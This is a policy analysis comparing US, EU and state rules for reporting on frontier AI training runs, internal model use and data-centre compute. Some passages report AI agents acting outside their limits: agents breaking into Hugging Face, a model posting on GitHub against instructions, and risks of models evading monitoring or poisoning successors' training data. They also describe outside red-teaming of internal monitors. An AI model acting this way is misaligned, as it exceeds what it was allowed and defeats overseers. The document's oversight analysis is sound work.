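Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the date its model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will (see ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*). The notification must include the information that shows the model meets the threshold, and the developer can also use it to rebut the presumption that the model poses systemic risk.

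Developers can give notice early because they allocate the computing power in advance, according to the Act's explanation in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. The Act does not say exactly when a company "knows" that it will cross the threshold, which could be when managers approve the budget or when they reserve the chips. Commission guidelines from July 2025 narrow the range by calling for developers to estimate the total computing power before a large pre-training run begins. This avoids the gap in the US calendar, but the notification contains much less than answers to BIS would have. It establishes that a large model is coming, but need not cover how the company guards the weights or what its tests have found.

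The Code of Practice covers much of the rest through two documents. One is the safety framework, which a signatory must have in place within four weeks of notifying the Commission. The company sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. The framework defines levels of risk in terms of measurable capabilities, gives reasons for them and lists the safeguards that each level requires. It also states when the company expects a model to exceed the highest level reached so far, assigns responsibility inside the company, and sets points during development for lighter tests.

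The other document is the model report, which is due by the time the company puts the model on the EU market. A company acting in good faith may take up to 15 business days longer if it supplies an interim report on time. The report describes the model, its training and its behavior, and includes the risk analysis, test results, safeguards and any available reports from outside evaluators. The company must also justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and describe conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. Signatories update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. However, the Code does not require signatories to send the AI Office the results of the lighter tests as they come in, so the Office may see nothing from a run until the model is ready for sale.

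Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the roughly two dozen companies on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that don't sign the Code still have to comply with the Act, but must show their compliance in some other way.

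The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Within weeks, it had sent more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia requests for information about safety, security and how they train their models, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

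The requests followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that they are a preliminary step before any formal investigation. The Commission did not name the recipients. Its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said it had not written to every developer because it was already in close dialogue with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company that received no letter had satisfied the Commission or had not attracted its attention.

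### From giving notice to asking permission

Early reporting proposals focused mainly on sharing information. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Noam Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers report safety-critical information to government, other companies and civil society. They expected this to help developers manage risks and policymakers write better-targeted rules. Nikhil Mulani and Jess Whittlestone outlined a scheme for sharing information about foundation models with the British government. Under such proposals, developers inform others of their work but do not wait for their consent.

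In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes how a duty to notify could gradually become a requirement for approval. In the first phase, companies tell the government about planned frontier runs. As models become more capable, regulators start to require a risk assessment before a run begins, possibly in the form of a safety case like those nuclear plant operators submit. It would contain evidence about the expected capabilities and risks, information security details, and testing plans. Independent assessors could comment on the case or carry out the assessment themselves. Eventually a regulator might have to approve particular runs in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. A run would not go ahead unless the developer could show that the risks were low enough.

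Belfield argues that this would add little work, because companies already spend months planning such runs and assessing their risks. He also expects only five to ten companies to be involved. But he acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that people often learn what a model can do only after training. A safety case written before a run would have to rely on forecasts, including extrapolation from smaller models, and these may miss the abilities that most worry regulators. The evidence on security would be better, since an assessor can examine a company's defences against weight theft before training begins. A regulator could also approve a run on condition that the company pauses to test the model at set points.

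Requiring approval would cost companies more than requiring notice because their chips may sit idle while a regulator decides. Renting 100,000 chips at $1.80 an hour each costs about $4.3 million a day, so a month's delay could cost about $130 million if the company had no other use for them. A company would also have reason to understate the risks in its application. Regulators would need strict deadlines and the expertise to refuse an application for good reasons.

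A US president probably could not set up such a system alone. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) concludes that existing powers are unlikely to support a complete oversight regime, and that the executive should not normally create a comprehensive licensing programme without Congress.

### One training run under three regimes

Suppose a large Californian developer, which already has models above every threshold and has signed the EU Code, decides on 1 March to train a new model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Training runs from 1 June to 30 September, and the company releases the model worldwide on 1 December. Suppose also that, if its rule had taken effect, BIS would have sent its questions a week after each quarterly notice.

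| Date | US draft rule | EU Act and Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May, one month before training | BIS knows of the planned run from the 15 April notice. Detailed answers are due on 22 May. | The AI Office has known since mid-March that the model is coming. It also holds the company's existing safety framework. | The company's framework is public. Nothing reveals the run. |
| 1 August, midway | BIS has answers on the plans, the security of the run and the protection of weights. Answers to its July questions are due on 21 August. | The AI Office has any updates to the framework. It can request more but receives no test results automatically. | The framework remains public. The state need not receive any report on the run itself. |
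| 1 December, release | BIS has the red-team results available when the company answered its October questions, by 21 November. Later results arrive in the new year. | The AI Office receives the full model report, or an interim one with the rest to follow within 15 business days. | The company publishes a report on the model, with summaries of its risk assessments and of the part played by outside evaluators. |

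The EU hears of this run earliest, though only in outline. BIS would have learned the most before training started, including how the company intended to protect the weights. California gives the public information that the other two regimes keep mostly within government, but only once the model is out. (The company must also send the state regular summaries of risks from models it uses internally, which might mention an early version.)

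If the company decided on the run only on 20 April, the EU notice would come first. It would be due by 4 May, while the report to BIS would not be due until 15 July, six weeks into training. If the company had no plans to offer the model in Europe, it could argue that it did not owe the EU notice. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

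All three regimes provide little current information during a training run. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that developers report at regular intervals, and also whenever "effective compute" (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) has grown by a set factor or a model shows a capability on a specified list. Developers' own safety frameworks have used similar triggers for testing. In 2025, OpenAI's framework called for evaluations at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase.

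If the imagined developer first reported at 10^25 operations and then at every fourfold increase, its reports would fall about 6, 24 and 98 days into the four-month run. Officials would get two early reports and then none for over ten weeks, which is one reason to also require reports at set times. Hastings-Woodhouse designed the scheme for a project run by the US government, in which technical teams report to the project's leaders. A private company reporting to a regulator would have more reason to choose tests that don't set off any trigger, so the rule would need to specify the tests too. She also wants teams to be required to report a capability at a level well below the one at which work must stop, so that leaders have time to act.

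### Whether the government may demand the reports

The draft US rule depended on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president broad powers over industry for national defence. Technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists attacked the use of these emergency powers before the pilot survey went out, according to AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024). National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* argued that Congress should consider reforms before renewing the act, given such novel readings of it. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, observed that the order's testing and reporting requirements relied on a defence statute, although much of the order's motivation came from broader social harms such as discrimination and job losses.

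BIS was using a power to gather information, which is narrower than the phrase "emergency powers" suggests. One section of the act lets the president require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. It specifically covers studies of whether US industry can support national defence. The law firm Skadden (2024) accepted that BIS has authority to conduct industry surveys. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, places Biden's reporting requirement under the act's information-gathering title, not the title that lets a president compel production.

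The government's case was strongest for products the armed forces might buy. Makers of aircraft, sensors and security software already build AI into their products, so officials have reason to ask whether the underlying models are reliable and well protected. BIS also wanted to know about dangerous capabilities so that the defence industry could prepare for adversaries who might use them. That purpose is further removed from a study of industrial capacity, and a permanent quarterly duty goes beyond an occasional survey. No court had ruled on these points before the revocation. The act also needs periodic renewal, and the extension that Lawfare described ran only through September 2026.

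A company could also object that a duty to report is compelled speech, which the US First Amendment restricts. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have generally allowed governments to require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures in commerce. But in 2024, a federal appeals court ruled against California in two cases about requirements to disclose opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it found that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it found the same about a requirement to assess in writing how online services might expose children to harmful content.

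By that reasoning, a government can fairly safely require developers to report the number of operations in a run and the score on a test. A duty to explain why a catastrophic risk is acceptable is easier to challenge because the answer is a judgment. Publication probably adds legal risk too, so California's SB 53 is more open to challenge than a confidential survey would have been. The law reduces this risk by having companies describe their own policies and assessments instead of adopting the state's view of the danger.

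### Keeping the reports safe and making use of them

The answers to BIS would have shown who held each model's weights and how each company protected them. The law firm Hinckley Allen warned of the security risks of storing such data. Companies were to submit their notices by email, and SIIA criticised encrypting an attachment and then emailing the password separately, since anyone who got into the inbox would have both. It suggested a dedicated portal and an isolated storage system. All three trade groups wanted a clear exemption from freedom of information requests, although the draft already treated the answers as confidential.

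MIRI replied that developers should still report sensitive information, but that it should be protected in three tiers. The highest tier would hold secrets about algorithms, the locations of weights and details of cyber defences. The middle tier would hold the results of dangerous-capability tests and be open to selected agencies and trusted partners. The lowest would hold information that posed minimal risk. But MIRI also wanted BIS to collect information on recent breakthroughs in training efficiency, security incidents and employees who had left, all of which would make a leak more damaging. The Defense Production Act allows officials to inspect records on a company's premises, so BIS could have asked for a summary and examined the most sensitive details on site.

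When reports are confidential, outside researchers cannot point out errors in them. California makes more information public. Its developers may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Chaudhry proposed a confidential channel through which employees could tell BIS about national security risks, which would provide a check even when reports stay secret. The AI Office now has a whistleblower tool, according to Fortune (2026).

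Officials also have to understand what they receive. SIIA warned that broad questions would produce more data than BIS could use, and MIRI, which favoured broader questions, agreed that the bureau would need expert help to assess the answers on security. Chaudhry wanted raw red-team data as well as averages, because an average can hide a single attempt in which a model gave dangerous help. He also asked for anonymous profiles of the testers, with their expertise and any conflicts of interest. Readers need this detail to judge whether a reassuring result came from a capable team, but they need specialists to interpret it.

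The EU has more staff for this work than before, but still not many. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees were working on AI safety in the months before the office's powers took effect, and Fortune reported a planned expansion of 38 people. The staff now have to read answers from more than 30 companies as well as the model reports. In the United States, MIRI suggested in 2024 that BIS pass dangerous-capability results to the government's AI testing institute, now CAISI, whose staff run such tests themselves. BIS could then have concentrated on plans and security, which are closer to its usual work.

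## Reporting on models used only inside the company

California and the EU require model reports when a model goes on sale, but a developer can use the model internally long before that. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's staff were doing research with models that no customer could use. Three unreleased models had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A government learns nothing about such a model from reports tied to release until the model is released, and may never receive those reports if the company keeps the model internal.

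### What can go wrong before release

Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, argued in January 2025 that AI models can be dangerous before public deployment. He pointed to theft, sabotage and models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). Chan also warned that policymakers cannot assess the risks if only the developer has the facts.

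A model's weights can be stolen as soon as they exist. Deleting a dangerous model later may not help much because, as Barnett points out, the developer may be unable to prove to others that it has destroyed every copy.

A model used for research inside a company also tends to have more access than one that answers customers, and may be able to change the company's code, its training data or the systems that hold the weights. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model could distort safety research, plant flaws in software or poison its successor's training data. The developer might then release the successor without knowing about the defect. Models have already acted outside their limits during internal work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

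A model that is not very dangerous itself may also help build one that is. Barnett argues that a model able to automate AI research could rapidly improve algorithms by running, without another large training run. That work would not count toward compute thresholds.

Internal use has some safety advantages over release. Far fewer people can misuse the model, and the developer can record everything it does and switch it off. Companies also take some precautions of their own. Before Anthropic opened its Mythos Preview model to wide internal use, it set aside 24 hours to test whether the model would act against its developer's intentions. But outsiders can't judge whether 24 hours was enough without seeing what the tests covered and found.

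### Two proposals from 2026

Existing laws and proposals mostly left open what a developer should disclose, so Charnock and colleagues set out to specify it. They count a model as internally deployed if the developer uses it for privileged tasks, which shape the company's research or core systems, such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models. Earlier definitions covered only models that no one but their developer could use. Under the new definition, a model sold to the public also counts if it helps to train the next one. This makes sense because selling access to a model does not make its internal use any safer.

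The proposed disclosures fall into four categories:

| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose | What outsiders could learn | Main objection to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Relation to public models; scores on tests of coding and AI research; share of the computation for running models internally that goes to these models | Whether abilities have jumped before a release | Competitors could learn of a new model and speed up their own work |
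| Use | Tasks; how long models work without human steering; share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | How far an error could spread before anyone noticed | The answers could reveal valuable working methods |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and controls; attempts to defeat them; results of tests for misalignment | Whether the safeguards suit the risk | Attackers, or a misaligned model, could exploit the details |
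| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; responses to worrying behaviour; how often policies are reviewed | Whether a few insiders control a powerful system | Companies might examine themselves less closely to avoid publishing bad news |

Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies unable to report everything at once begin with four items: the behaviours they monitor and their planned responses, the ways their internal models surpass public ones, their safeguards, and the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. They chose these because they expected large benefits for little burden. Only the last is a number, which an auditor could check against the company's records. It could still mislead, since a reviewer who approves hundreds of changes a day may not be reading any of them properly.

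Each developer would publish a general account and give the sensitive details privately to regulators, such as California's Office of Emergency Services and the AI Office, or to independent evaluators such as METR. For now, companies would decide which details to make public. That would protect trade secrets and security, but it would also let a company keep an embarrassing answer out of the public version.

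Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate periodic report to a section in the model report issued at release, because much internal work never leads to one particular product. A developer would report whenever its internal use changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. The fixed interval is easy to enforce, and the other trigger covers changes that need to be reported sooner.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had published its own guide in April 2026, *Risk reporting for developers' internal AI model use*, by Delaney and colleagues. Under the guide, a company updates its report when something invalidates the argument in the safety case it published earlier, and writes more if capability or risk has risen more. For example, a company might argue that its model cannot evade monitoring because the model has no access to the monitoring software. If engineers later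 grant that access, the argument fails and the company needs to write a new report. If nothing important has changed, a short confirmation is enough.

Treating a change as significant when the existing safety case no longer covers it directs effort to the changes that matter, but it depends on the company recognising that its own safety case has failed. Charnock and colleagues adopt this as a possible test, but say developers should also report new privileged uses even if they believe the old safety case covers them. They acknowledge that such changes may be frequent, which could tempt companies to rush their reports.

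Both schemes depend on honest reporting. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record can be held against them later. That seems optimistic for models that outsiders never see, since the record is of little use if nobody can discover that it is wrong. Some companies have voluntarily given outsiders access, which has already proved useful. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In May 2026, METR published the first assessment of internal-deployment risk across several companies, after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

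### What the law requires

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer's public safety framework must explain how the company reviews risks and safeguards before it uses a model extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the Office in writing.

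The Office receives only a summary of the company's assessment of catastrophic risk, and the law does not specify what the summary must contain. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company could therefore leave out a smaller accident, even one that showed its controls were weak.

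SB 53 exempts the summaries from California's public records law, so the public has no right to see them. Starting in 2027, the statute requires annual public reports on critical safety incidents, but it does not require a published count of the summaries, so outsiders cannot tell whether every covered company has filed one. They can read the companies' frameworks and whatever risk reports the companies choose to publish.

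New York's RAISE Act will require confidential quarterly summaries from January 2027, and the frameworks under the act must also address internal use. Charnock and colleagues name the state's Department of Financial Services as a recipient of such information. Illinois's law resembles California's but adds independent audits, which could let an outsider compare a company's stated practices with its records.

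The EU Code requires more detail about use, but generally at a later stage. The model report must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including in the development, oversight or evaluation of other models. The report would therefore reveal that a model had helped to build its successor, but it is due only when the model reaches the EU market. A recital in the AI Act says that the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a developer's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. It is debatable whether writing the code for the next commercial model is "essential".

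The Code's duty to report serious incidents covers a model's whole life cycle, so the AI Office may learn of a serious accident before the model is released. Unlike California, the Code does not require regular summaries for models that stay inside the company, though the summaries California's Office receives may contain little detail.

### When AI does the research

Automated AI research is particularly hard for these rules to cover, because a company's progress can speed up without any single event that must be reported. In their Carnegie Endowment report, Singer and colleagues list recursive self-improvement, which they describe as AI fully automating AI research, among the challenges California has not yet addressed.

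In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude leads. The share was under 1% in February and 26% in August, with humans still supervising the work. Only Anthropic can currently produce this figure, because only it has the records of who did what. The company also used its own models to rate the work. If a newer model rates AI contributions more generously than an older one, the index could rise without any change in the research. A regulator would need a fixed definition of "leads" and a sample of tasks for people to rate independently.

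Other measures of the same company give very different numbers. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. In informal polls and interviews later in the year, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive.

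Surveys of this kind are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey behind that conclusion had problems with sample size and question framing, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. METR also faulted Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

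The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team examined internal performance data, training computation, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI but called the figure uncertain. METR did not think AI could yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

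The main estimate depends heavily on method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent research as a whole. A company's progress could double while its gains in code or personal productivity are much larger, because progress also depends on experiments, computing power and judgment. A government that received only one of these figures could easily misjudge the pace of development.

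Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions had occurred. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies have given it access and credits for using their models. The commercial reason for redaction is plausible, but it would not justify withholding the same evidence from a regulator that could keep it secure.

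Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, proposes that developers give such evidence to the federal government in confidence. Its blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), would cover developers that have begun or completed a training run of at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The scheme borrows from the reports that listed companies file with US financial regulators. Developers would file every quarter, and also within four business days of discovering a material change in how far AI has automated their research.

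The main measure would be the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work in each category of research. ARI prefers this to a company's estimate of the human hours saved, because an auditor can check computing records. The measure is imperfect because a badly designed agent can use a great deal of computing power and discover nothing. A company might also label a task as supervised because a person looks at it briefly. ARI would therefore require companies to report the share of autonomous outputs that a human examined and provide evidence that the oversight was meaningful. Reviewers would need enough information and a small enough workload to assess what the AI had done, and the power to intervene before others built on it.

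Most of the filings would stay confidential. Companies would publish summaries covering only their safety, evaluation and oversight work, and the government would publish a yearly report on the industry. Knowingly false statements would bring penalties, but no company would be penalized for a truthful disclosure alone. That protection would give developers less reason to hide an uncomfortable figure, though regulators could still use the figure as grounds for a closer examination.

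ARI returned to the subject in October with a proposed framework to give the federal government more information about how AI is used to build new models, as DiMolfetta reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026). A bipartisan House bill would help federal evaluators learn whether models can do AI research on their own, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* (2026). Measuring that ability would help, but it would not show how much research a company had handed over to its models.

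The four-day deadline runs from discovery, so it does not help while the company itself is unaware of a change. The Romanian article *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale* reports that Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing of 2 November that it had failed to identify significant accelerations in its development before they happened, and might fail again. Quarterly figures collected the same way each time would let a regulator look for a trend the developer had missed.

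### The GitHub case of July 2026

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused and later restored internal use of a model designed to work on long tasks. The model had gone against its instructions by posting publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. On that description, nobody stole weights or suffered serious harm, so the event may well have fallen short of the legal definitions of a reportable incident. A government concerned about internal deployment would still want to know about such behaviour.

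The table shows what each regime or proposal would have told a government if the event did not qualify as a reportable incident.

| Rule or proposal | What the government would have learned | When |
|---|---|---|
| Draft US reporting rule of 2024 (never in force) | The event, if one of the questions covered it | With the next quarterly answers, up to about three months later |
| California's SB 53 | Possibly a mention in the summary of internal-use risks | Up to three months later, or on the company's own agreed schedule |
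| EU Act and Code | Possibly an account in the model report | When the model reached the EU market, if it ever did |
| New York's and Illinois's laws | Nothing, because neither was in force | Not applicable |
| Charnock and colleagues | The behaviour the company monitors, its response and the change in use | At the time of a significant change, or within 90 days |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | A revised safety case, if the event undermined the old one | When the company accepted that its earlier argument had failed |
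| ARI's blueprint | A filing, if the pause materially changed how much research AI was doing | Within four business days of discovering the change |

Officials therefore learned more from OpenAI's voluntary disclosure than any binding rule then guaranteed them. New York's quarterly summaries would have made little difference, because they resemble California's. The proposals by Charnock and colleagues and by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy would have been more useful, because when a model posts publicly against instructions, that is evidence against any safety case that relies on the model staying within its limits.

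The decision to restore the model deserves as much attention as the pause. To judge it, officials would need to know what the model had posted, how quickly staff noticed, what the company changed, and whether the company then tried to provoke the same behaviour again. Charnock and colleagues come closest to requesting these facts, since they propose asking about planned responses and stress tests of safeguards. But a report that arrived up to 90 days later could have reached officials after the model was back in use, when they could question OpenAI's decision but no longer influence it.

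## Monitoring training through chips, cloud providers and data centres

OpenAI chose what to disclose about the GitHub episode, and officials had no second record to compare with its account. For training runs, they can get one by tracking the hardware. A large run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, and the data centres that hold them draw as much power as a town. Few firms make the chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while the goods controlled for nuclear purposes have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. A government can therefore learn something about a developer's capacity from chipmakers, cloud companies, electricity suppliers and local permit offices, without asking the developer.

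### How much power a large run draws

A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips 100 days. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, because the processors, memory and networking around the chips need power too. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates the size of data centres, adds 14% for other computing equipment:

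29,000 chips × 1.275 kilowatts × 1.14 ≈ 42 megawatts

This is the site's IT power, the power its computing equipment uses. Cooling and electrical losses typically add 20% to 40%, which brings the whole building to 51 to 59 megawatts.

A load of that size is hard to hide in a small town but modest by the standards of late 2026. The largest sites known to Epoch AI are up to 25 times bigger. The table gives each site's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match its performance. The last column assumes that each H100-equivalent delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second.

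| Site | Owner | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^26 FLOP using the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | – | 42 | 29,000 | 100 days |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 3.8 days |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 3.5 days |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 2.8 days |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 | 2.6 days |

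A developer using all of Colossus 2 could pass California's threshold in under three days. It could also pass the threshold by training on less than 3% of the chips for 100 days while the rest served customers, and nobody could tell the difference from the site's power supply. The size of a data centre therefore limits what a company can train but does not show whether it is training anything.

### What outside observers can infer

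Epoch finds data centres through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment on or around the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. To count the cooling fans, Epoch buys images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

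The fans help show how much power the computers use, because nearly all the power that enters a computer leaves it as heat. Epoch used the specifications of hundreds of products to work out how much heat a cooling unit of a given type and size can remove. To calculate the IT power, it multiplies that figure by the number of units and divides by an allowance for heat from other equipment. At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow stated in a permit document implied almost exactly the same number.

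Permits are useful on their own. A data centre usually needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application lists the generators and their capacity. Some applications also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned.

Epoch says that about 80% of its estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the 42-megawatt example, this means a range of 30 to 59 megawatts. Where Epoch could compare its cooling model with other evidence, the results were between 77% and 118% of the reference figure, but it had tuned the model on the same data, so the comparison somewhat overstates the model's accuracy. The model produced a larger error, an impossible 1.5 gigawatts, when Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers. The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans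 outside.

Estimating computing capacity from power adds further error, because Epoch often has to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time. Identifying the user can be even harder. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole site at 237 megawatts and 199,000 H100-equivalents but marks the likely user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". Developers often rent their computing power under secret agreements, so a satellite image of a building may not show whose model is inside.

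On 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The database is most likely to miss sites below 100 megawatts, and one such site could easily support a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

Unlike any reporting law, these methods work in countries that report nothing. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. At the same efficiency, that would still be enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 37 days. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite imagery as one of several ways to verify future international agreements. The largest sites take a year or more to build, so a government can also see capacity coming well before a company uses it.

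### Reports from the owners of clusters

President Biden's order of October 2023 would have replaced some of this guesswork with official records. It required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power (Federal Register, 2023). The order's interim definition covered any set of machines in a single data centre that had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and was theoretically capable of 10^20 operations per second.

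The Commerce Department's September 2024 draft rule, published in the Federal Register, raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines share a data centre. A company therefore could not have avoided the rule by splitting a cluster between neighbouring buildings joined by a fast link.

The threshold for computing speed was high. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, and the draft did not specify which to use. A reportable cluster would have needed at least 100,000 H100s by the 16-bit measure or 50,000 by the 8-bit measure. The 29,000 chips in the example would fall below the threshold either way, although they can complete a run large enough to report. A cluster just below the threshold could finish such a run in about a month at 40% of its top speed.

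The developer would still have had to report the run itself. But cluster reports are meant to let officials check on developers, and for clusters of this size officials would have had no cluster report to compare with the developer's. A threshold of about 3 × 10^19 operations per second would have closed this gap by covering any cluster able to complete 10^26 operations in 100 days.

The draft never became final, so officials received no cluster reports apart from some answers to the department's 2024 survey. The laws in California and New York impose duties on developers and do not create a register of clusters.

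### Cloud companies as a source of information

Many developers rent their chips, and the companies that rent them out have to know who is paying and how much each customer uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024) proposed a rule that would have used this information. It would have applied to US providers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning servers that customers rent to run their own software.

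The proposal had two main parts. The first required providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, as banks do, and to make sure foreign resellers did the same. It came from an order President Trump signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers under false names. Providers had told the department that they collected no standard set of data on new customers, though they normally asked for an email address and a means of payment.

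The second part came from Biden's order. A provider would have had to report any transaction it knew could let a foreign customer train a large model with potential uses in hacking. The report would have had to name the customer and state that the training run existed. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, which officials could infer from wilful blindness. A provider therefore could not have avoided the duty just by declining to look at its own records.

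Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the proposal left the technical definition of a large model for later. Biden's order contained an interim definition, which required both a training run of more than 10^26 operations and a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second in one data centre. A foreign company that rented 29,000 H100s for 100 days would have met only the first condition, so its provider would not have had to report the run.

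Some commenters on an earlier version doubted that identity checks would work, because capable hackers know how to get past them. Others warned that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States. The department offered exemptions to companies with good programmes against abuse, which some commenters thought defeated the purpose. A customer could also rent computing power for a training run from several providers under different names, and none of them would see the whole run.

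A March 2025 copy of AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as proposed and not enacted. By then, the revocation of Biden's order had removed the instruction on which the training reports were based, though the identity checks were also based on the 2021 order.

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and co-authors argued that cloud companies could act as intermediaries between governments and developers by securing the models on their servers, keeping records, verifying what customers say about their work, and cutting off customers who break the rules. The records a provider can use to work out a job's total computation can also indicate whether the job is training.

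Cloud providers are independent of the developer at some sites but not at others. Amazon owns the New Carlisle data centre that Anthropic uses, and Oracle owns the one in Abilene that OpenAI uses, so a second company could confirm or contradict each developer's figures. Google and SpaceXAI train models on chips they own, so the provider's records come from the developer itself. Even a separate provider may hesitate to report a customer that accounts for billions of dollars of its revenue.

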